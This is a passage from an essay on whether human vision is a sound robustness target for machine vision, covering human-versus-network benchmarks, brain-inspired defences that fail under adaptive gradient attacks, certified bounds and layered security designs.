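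Researchers therefore need to check separately that the surrogate is still improving. Predicting responses to ordinary photographs is a poor check, since Prince and colleagues report that hundreds of networks score nearly the same on such tests. A better check is whether the viewer responds to an altered picture as strongly as the surrogate predicts. In Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues' experiments on monkeys, the surrogate predicted fairly well which patterns of activity would be easiest to produce, but it overestimated how strongly the neurons would respond. Such a gap shows that the surrogate still has room to improve.

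Even perfect control over the pictures a surrogate produces would not be enough. Wang and colleagues explain how a surrogate can give too much weight to a feature that hardly varies in natural photographs, but it can also give such a feature too little. Suppose a neuron's response is c + 5f, where c varies a lot in ordinary photographs (a standard deviation of 10) and f hardly varies (0.1). A surrogate that predicts c and ignores f will correlate with the true response at more than 0.998. An attack that moves a distance of 1 along c will raise the response by 1, as predicted, but the best attack of the same size would raise it by √26, or about 5.1. More photographs of the same kind would do little to reveal the mistake, so the attack would level off at about a fifth of its possible strength.

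Using surrogates of very different kinds would help, because they are less likely to miss the same feature. Another check is whether the procedure can find a known weakness. Carlini and colleagues suggest testing a new attack on deliberately insecure networks. Reznik and colleagues checked their own test in a similar way, by simulating viewers who categorised pictures as one of the networks did. That network matched 85.5–87.9% of the simulated answers, so the test could have detected a good model of people if it had included one.

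Since researchers can't deliberately plant a weakness in a person's vision, they could use viewers who already have a known one. They could include people with red-green colour deficiency, without identifying them to the attack procedure, and measure how often it finds that these viewers confuse certain colours. That rate would give a rough estimate of d for one kind of weakness. If the procedure missed this fairly obvious weakness in most of them, its failure to find subtler ones in other people would be very weak evidence that none exist.

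## Is human robustness still a good target for machine vision?

Researchers use human vision as a target in four ways: as proof that robust vision is possible, as a score for networks to reach, as a pattern of judgements to match, and as a mechanism to copy. Discounting human robustness because it may come from obscurity weakens the proof and the score most, since both depend on how people would fare against an informed attacker. It hardly affects the pattern of judgements, because researchers can record what people call a picture without assuming that people can't be fooled. It weakens the reason for copying a mechanism, but researchers can test the copy's robustness by attacking it.

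### Proof that robust vision is possible

Elsayed and colleagues write that if we knew the brain could resist a certain class of adversarial examples, this would be an existence proof for a similar mechanism in machines. Human vision might be proof that one system can be both accurate and robust. Robustness alone needs no such proof, because a classifier that labels every picture "panda" will never change its answer, although it is useless.

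So far, robust networks have been less accurate than the best ordinary networks on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 186 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, and found none that matched the best ordinary network. The average shortfall was between 7.7 and 29.5 percentage points, depending on the set of pictures and on how large an alteration the networks were meant to withstand. Some of this gap arises because robust networks often use older or weaker architectures. Compared with ordinary networks with the same or similar architectures, their average shortfall was 3.5 to 17.5 points.

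Some theorists argue that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is inherent and not a result of poor training. People would be a counterexample if they were both accurate and robust in the worst case. But the evidence that they are robust in the worst case is mostly that weak attacks have failed, so it is not a strong argument against these theorists. People do show that a system can recognise objects well and still hardly react to alterations computed on ordinary networks. That is encouraging for a designer who expects only such attacks.

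Without the human example, robust and accurate vision may still be possible. Researchers just have one reason fewer to expect it.

### A score to reach

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, by Bartoldson and colleagues, gives the best-known human score and puts human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures at 90.46%. According to Bunzel, the best network on RobustBench classifies 75.28% correctly at the same budget of 8 steps. Networks therefore seem to be about 15 points less accurate than people.

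The two figures do not measure the same thing. RobustBench attacks each network with alterations computed on that network, while the human viewers saw only the 2,629 pictures that had fooled Bartoldson's own network. They got about 64% of these right, and the researchers credited them with the other 7,371 as well:

$$\frac{7{,}371+1{,}675}{10{,}000}\approx 90.46\%$$

With this method, people can never score below the network. Someone who guessed at random among the ten categories would get about 263 of the 2,629 pictures right, and the formula would give them a score of 76.3%, which is higher than the best score on RobustBench.

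GPT-4 got 44.12% of the 2,629 pictures in the same test right, which gives it a score of 85.31%. That is about ten points above the best network on the leaderboard, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 is that much more robust, because nobody had attacked GPT-4 either.

Bartoldson and colleagues call the 90% human figure an estimated upper bound, and they explain in a footnote that it does not represent how people would do if someone attacked them. They wanted to know how many altered pictures still show what their labels say, because a network can't reasonably be expected to classify the rest. The figure is useful as a rough ceiling for the benchmark, but not as a measure of human robustness.

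The human figure is surprisingly close to another of their results. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of synthetic data to estimate how robustness grows with scale, and predicted that it would level off near 90% even with unlimited data of perfect quality. They take the agreement as a sign that both results reflect the same limit. The agreement may be partly a coincidence, because the human figure depends on three viewers and on which network the attack targeted.

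By one estimate, reaching the ceiling by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that ten times as much training data lowered the success rate of attacks by only about 3.2% on average, and a network ten times as large lowered it by about 13.4%.

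RobustBench has changed little, and the newest network Bunzel found on it dates from 2024. On ImageNet, where the budget is 4 steps, the top network classifies 62.12% of attacked pictures correctly, but there is no human figure to compare this with. The leaderboard's scores are also upper bounds, because a better attack could lower them, just as one halved the decoy defence's accuracy.

Measuring human robustness properly would require attacks fitted to people, and the human score would fall as those attacks improved. Guo and colleagues' comparison of monkey neurons with network units suggests that the best networks may already have caught up on some measures. Researchers aiming for "human-level robustness" could therefore reach their goal without anyone noticing, or reach it because the estimate for humans had dropped.

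### A pattern of judgements to match

Researchers could also aim for networks that give the same answers as people. This target requires people to agree with each other, which they mostly do, but not to be hard to fool. In Reznik and colleagues' experiment, the majority answer among the other viewers predicted a person's answer about 85% of the time, while the four adversarially trained networks did so about half the time.

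The design kept the networks' average agreement with people close to 50%, but an individual network could still have agreed with people consistently, and none did. When all ten viewers gave the same answer for a picture, the four networks agreed with them only 45.3–54.5% of the time. When viewers said they were certain, other viewers predicted their answers about 93% of the time, while the networks did so 48.0–52.6% of the time. The low agreement therefore did not come from people guessing at unrecognisable blobs.

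A finer measure that also accounted for the viewers' and networks' confidence showed a weak positive relationship for the two convolutional networks and no significant relationship for the two transformers.

Greater robustness did not make the networks agree with people more often. ResNet-101 was the least robust of the four, with 42.2% accuracy under attack, and Swin-L was the most robust, with 62.3%. Yet on pictures designed to make other networks disagree, ResNet-101 agreed with people significantly more often than Swin-L did. Reznik and colleagues explain that adversarial training only controls a network's answers for pictures close to ordinary photographs. It does not directly determine where the boundary between "lion" and "garbage truck" lies further away. They therefore do not expect higher scores on RobustBench to make networks judge pictures more as people do.

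Networks that are more similar to humans also don't seem to be much more robust. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, compared 144 networks on 105 tests, many of which measure similarity to human behaviour or to activity in primate brains. They then attacked the networks at three small budgets. When the attack could change each pixel value by up to a quarter of a step, average similarity to human behaviour explained about 6% of the variation in robustness, and at 1 step it explained almost none. Average similarity to brain activity explained 9% and 3%. Some individual tests predicted robustness much better, especially those of texture and shape, so a designer who wants robustness would have to choose carefully which human traits to imitate.

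Reznik and colleagues suggest trying generative classifiers. An ordinary classifier learns only to tell categories apart, while a generative one learns what pictures of each category look like and picks the category that best accounts for a given picture. In earlier work on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, generative classifiers predicted people's answers better than ordinary ones did. Others, built from text-to-image generators, relied on shape about as much as people do and made mistakes similar to theirs. Nobody has yet shown that generative classifiers draw the boundaries between ImageNet's categories where people do.

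The main argument for keeping human vision as the goal is that human judgement sets the standard for what a network should see, whether or not someone could trick a person into a different judgement. Fort (2024), in *solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby*, compares adversarial robustness to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want. On this analogy, a network that resists attacks but calls a lion a garbage truck has failed, because people wanted it to see a lion.

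*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) hypothesises that networks will become robust only when their concepts match human ones in dimensionality, roughly the number of independent ways a picture can vary while still belonging to a category. Reznik's networks became partly robust without human-like judgement, but this doesn't refute the hypothesis. The most robust of them still failed on more than a third of attacked photographs, and full robustness might require the match in dimensionality.

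Fort's argument is convincing for systems meant to serve human viewers. A photo library should file a picture of a dog where the user would look for it, even if the user is wrong about the breed. The argument is weaker where the answer depends on facts. A network that matched people perfectly would make the same mistakes they make about moths and be fooled by every alteration that fools people.

### Mechanisms to copy

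Fort's own defence was inspired by biology and combined a network's views of a picture at several scales. He reported leading robustness with between a hundredth and a thousandth of the usual computation. Other researchers broke the defence with an adaptive attack later that year. This is a reason to check, for every brain-inspired defence, whether the attacker could compute gradients through the part copied from biology.

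The best-known example is *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020), by Dapello, Marques and colleagues. They had noticed that networks with a layer resembling V1, the first visual area of the primate cortex, were harder to attack, so they placed a simulation of V1 in front of ordinary networks and called the result VOneNets. The DiCarlo Lab, which released the software, reports that VOneNets beat the networks they were built on by 18% and the best methods of the time by 3%. The test combined white-box attacks with ordinary distortions such as blur, so these figures do not measure resistance to attack alone.

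Hoak and colleagues later tried to include seven VOneNets in their comparison but had to drop them all because AutoAttack did not run properly on them. They attribute this to altered or masked gradients and suggest that the earlier results may have overestimated the robustness of VOneNets. Their suspicion is reasonable, but they did not confirm it with a successful attack. An attack that fails to run doesn't show how many adversarial examples a network has, so testing the suspicion would require an attack designed for the simulated V1.

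Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020) ran a better test the same year in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*. One of their networks sampled each picture densely around a fixation point and sparsely elsewhere, as the retina does. Another took crops of several sizes around the same point, imitating the range of scales in V1. Each network averaged its predictions over five fixation points. The attacker's gradient always passed through the whole mechanism.

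Under this test, the mechanisms gave only limited protection. For pixel changes of up to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 5 steps), they improved accuracy by up to about 30 points, but in some tests by almost nothing. For larger changes, they made no significant difference. On CIFAR-10, both did worse than adversarial training, and their accuracy was close to zero for changes of up to 0.05. The retinal version was slightly more accurate than the comparison networks on unaltered ImageNet pictures, whereas defenses usually reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures.

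#### A childhood for networks

In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) copied how human vision develops instead of how it is wired. A newborn sees a blurred, low-contrast and nearly colourless world. The researchers used decades of measurements to plot how sharpness, contrast and colour in human vision change from birth to age 25, and degraded the training pictures to match. In the main version, each pass through the training pictures stood for two months of life.

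The networks came to rely heavily on shape. When a picture combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified it by shape 34% of the time, the main developmental version 83%, and adults about 96%. Most of the gain came from the slow development of contrast sensitivity, not from the initial blur that earlier researchers emphasised. Showing the networks the same degraded pictures in a random order worked less well.

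Lu and colleagues also attacked these networks with full access. Under the strongest attack, accuracy was 39%, compared with 11% for the ordinary network. This test was fairer than many because the developmental stages affect only training, so the finished network has no filter to block the gradient. But the researchers used standard gradient attacks, not AutoAttack or an attack designed for these networks. The strongest attack also had a budget of at most 0.001, which is about a quarter of one step on the 255-step pixel scale, or a sixteenth of the budget that RobustBench uses for ImageNet.

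This change is also a tenth of what the crocodile conjecture allows. On one of its training collections, the main version of the network classified about 59% of unaltered pictures correctly. If its accuracy on the pictures in the attack was similar, the shape-reliant network got about a third fewer pictures right after a change far too small to alter any object's shape. The result shows that a network can rely on shape and still be vulnerable to small alterations, which is evidence against Wichmann and Geirhos's step from relying on shape to resisting such alterations. However, the network is not a person, and adults rely on shape even more.

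#### A filter from the retina

The clearest test of a copied mechanism comes from Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*. Gap junctions are direct electrical links between neighbouring cells in the retina. If cell i has voltage Vᵢ and its neighbour j has voltage Vⱼ, the current that flows into cell i from j is

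$$I_{ij}=g\,(V_j-V_i)$$

where g is the conductance of the link. A cell that differs sharply from its neighbours is pulled towards them, so isolated speckles fade. The researchers simulated a sheet of such cells, one for each pixel, for 300 milliseconds, and fed the peak voltages to a network.

At first the researchers did not let the attacker's gradient pass through the filter. Three networks with the filter kept between 44% and 68% accuracy on greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures under a many-step attack. When the researchers also added speckle noise to the training pictures, two of the three reached 83% and 85%. But the same two scored only 76% and 79% against the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step. A many-step attack should do at least as much damage as a single-step one, so these results suggested that the filter was hiding the gradient.

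Their search for the smallest alteration that would change each network's answer also supports the same conclusion. It took more than ten times as many steps with the filter as with the other defences, although one of those defences required a larger alteration. The filter had made adversarial examples much harder to find without requiring correspondingly larger alterations.

Yue and colleagues then rewrote the filter as a network of 600 layers, one for each half-millisecond of simulated time, so that a gradient could pass through it. The filter no longer protected against the attacks. The researchers conclude that gap junctions probably mask the true gradient.

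They nevertheless think the eye may benefit from the filter, because the cortex sends no feedback to the retina. This defence fails against an informed attacker, who computes the gradient on a model of the eye, so the direction in which signals travel in the viewer makes no difference. Elsayed and colleagues had already computed gradients through a model of the retina and used the results to influence people.

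| Copied part | Did the attacker's gradient pass through it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated V1 (2020) | White-box attacks reported, but AutoAttack later failed to run | Robustness uncertain |
| Retinal and cortical fixations (2020) | Yes | Small gains at small budgets |
| Developmental training (2025) | Yes, since nothing stands in front of the network | Gains at a very small budget |
| Gap-junction filter (2026) | Not at first | Gains lost once it did |

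None of the four has passed a strong adaptive attack at the budgets that RobustBench uses, so "the brain does it this way" is not yet a reason to expect a mechanism to resist an informed attacker. This doesn't make biology a bad source of ideas, since most defences with other origins have failed too. Reddy and colleagues suggest that if no change brings such networks to human-level robustness, researchers should perhaps reject them as models of primate vision. That would be premature, because nobody yet knows how robust human vision is.

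### A copy that anyone can inspect

Suppose engineers eventually stop borrowing single parts and build a faithful software copy of one volunteer's vision. The copy gives the same answer as the volunteer to every picture, so it has the same worst-case robustness. If no 1% change can make the volunteer see a crocodile in the bananas, none can make the copy report one, and the engineers have the robustness they wanted.

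Practical resistance could fall, however, because whoever holds the copy can read every connection and compute the gradient. They can reset it after each picture, so that it never gets tired or remembers an earlier trial, and replay the same internal noise to see exactly what an alteration did. They can also test it on as many pictures as their hardware allows. At 1,000 pictures a second, the copy would give 100,000 answers in under two minutes, whereas a person would need about 1,000 laboratory sessions. Copying would therefore remove any protection that came from obscurity. In the terms that Uesato and colleagues use, it leaves the true risk L unchanged but allows the measured risk L̂ to rise towards it.

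Reznik and colleagues' experiment suggests a way to measure how much human robustness depends on obscurity. With a copy of one volunteer's visual system, researchers could target that person's vision as directly as they targeted the networks. The copy would replace one of the four networks, the search would look for pictures on which the copy and another network confidently disagreed, and ordinary viewers would judge the results. If the viewers sided with the copy about 85% of the time, the search would have found few weaknesses peculiar to the volunteer. If they sided with it only half the time, the volunteer's apparent robustness would have depended on nobody being able to run the search.

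The copy would also make the volunteer easier to attack, because it would give attackers the surrogate for human vision that they have always lacked. An alteration computed on the copy would work almost as well on the volunteer, and it would work on other people to the extent that they share the volunteer's weaknesses. Engineers who succeeded in giving machines human vision might therefore make human vision less secure.

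The owner could try to keep the copy secret and limit how many pictures anyone may submit. That would restore some obscurity, but a company that sells the copy inside cameras or phones would have to give attackers access to it. A better response is to repair the copy, which engineers can't do with a brain. They could attack it themselves, retrain it on the pictures that fool it, and replace it when someone finds more. After enough repairs it would no longer be a faithful copy. Human vision would have been a good starting point, but engineers would judge the repaired system by how well it withstood attack, not by how closely it resembled a person.

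### Targets that do not depend on people

A certified bound is a proof that no alteration below a certain size changes a classifier's answer. For example, take a classifier that answers "yes" when its score g is positive, and suppose someone has proved that g never changes faster than K per unit of straight-line distance. If g(x) is positive, the answer at x stays the same for every alteration δ with

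$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2<\frac{g(x)}{K}$$

The classifier that tests whether 3x + 4y exceeds 5 has a score of 2 at the point (1, 1), and its score changes by at most K = 5 per unit of distance. The bound is therefore 2/5 = 0.4, which is exactly the distance to the boundary. With a deep network, the smallest K that anyone can prove is usually much higher than the true one. If that K were 50, the bound would shrink to 0.04, although the nearest mistake might still be 0.4 away.

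A certified bound doesn't need to be adjusted for undiscovered attacks, because it doesn't depend on how hard anyone searched. But someone still has to choose a perturbation budget within which the label stays correct. Tramèr and colleagues' digit classifier had a valid proof of robustness, but for a budget large enough to turn one digit into another.

Engineers can also take the correct answers from facts about the world, such as the species of a moth or the result of a biopsy. A buyer could require a pedestrian detector to miss no more than one person in a million within 50 metres, under a stated list of alterations, without referring to how well a human driver sees. Bunzel adds that buyers need to know how much accuracy they lose by choosing a robust network. The most robust ImageNet network is 78.80% accurate on unaltered pictures, 12.2 points below the best ordinary one. A company might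 accept a loss of 2 points in exchange for protection against attacks, but a loss of 10 could make the network unusable.

If it turned out that the brain can be fooled, Elsayed and colleagues write, researchers should perhaps stop concentrating on models that resist adversarial examples and instead design systems that stay secure even when some of their parts are not. A car could combine a camera with radar and a map of stop signs. If an attacker had an independent 10% chance of defeating each of the three, all three would fail together once in a thousand attempts on average.

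Independence is difficult to achieve. Three neural networks that share a camera would not be independent, because an alteration computed to cause errors in one often causes errors in the others. The map is a better safeguard, since painting over a sign does not change the map. The design can also be public, as Kerckhoffs wanted, because its security does not depend on hiding how any part works.

Vision systems often include people. A website, for example, may send doubtful pictures to human moderators, assuming that whatever fooled the software will not fool them. That assumption is fair for alterations computed on an ordinary network, but it is not safe for large alterations computed on an adversarially trained one. Designers should therefore plan for cases where the moderator and the software make the same mistake.
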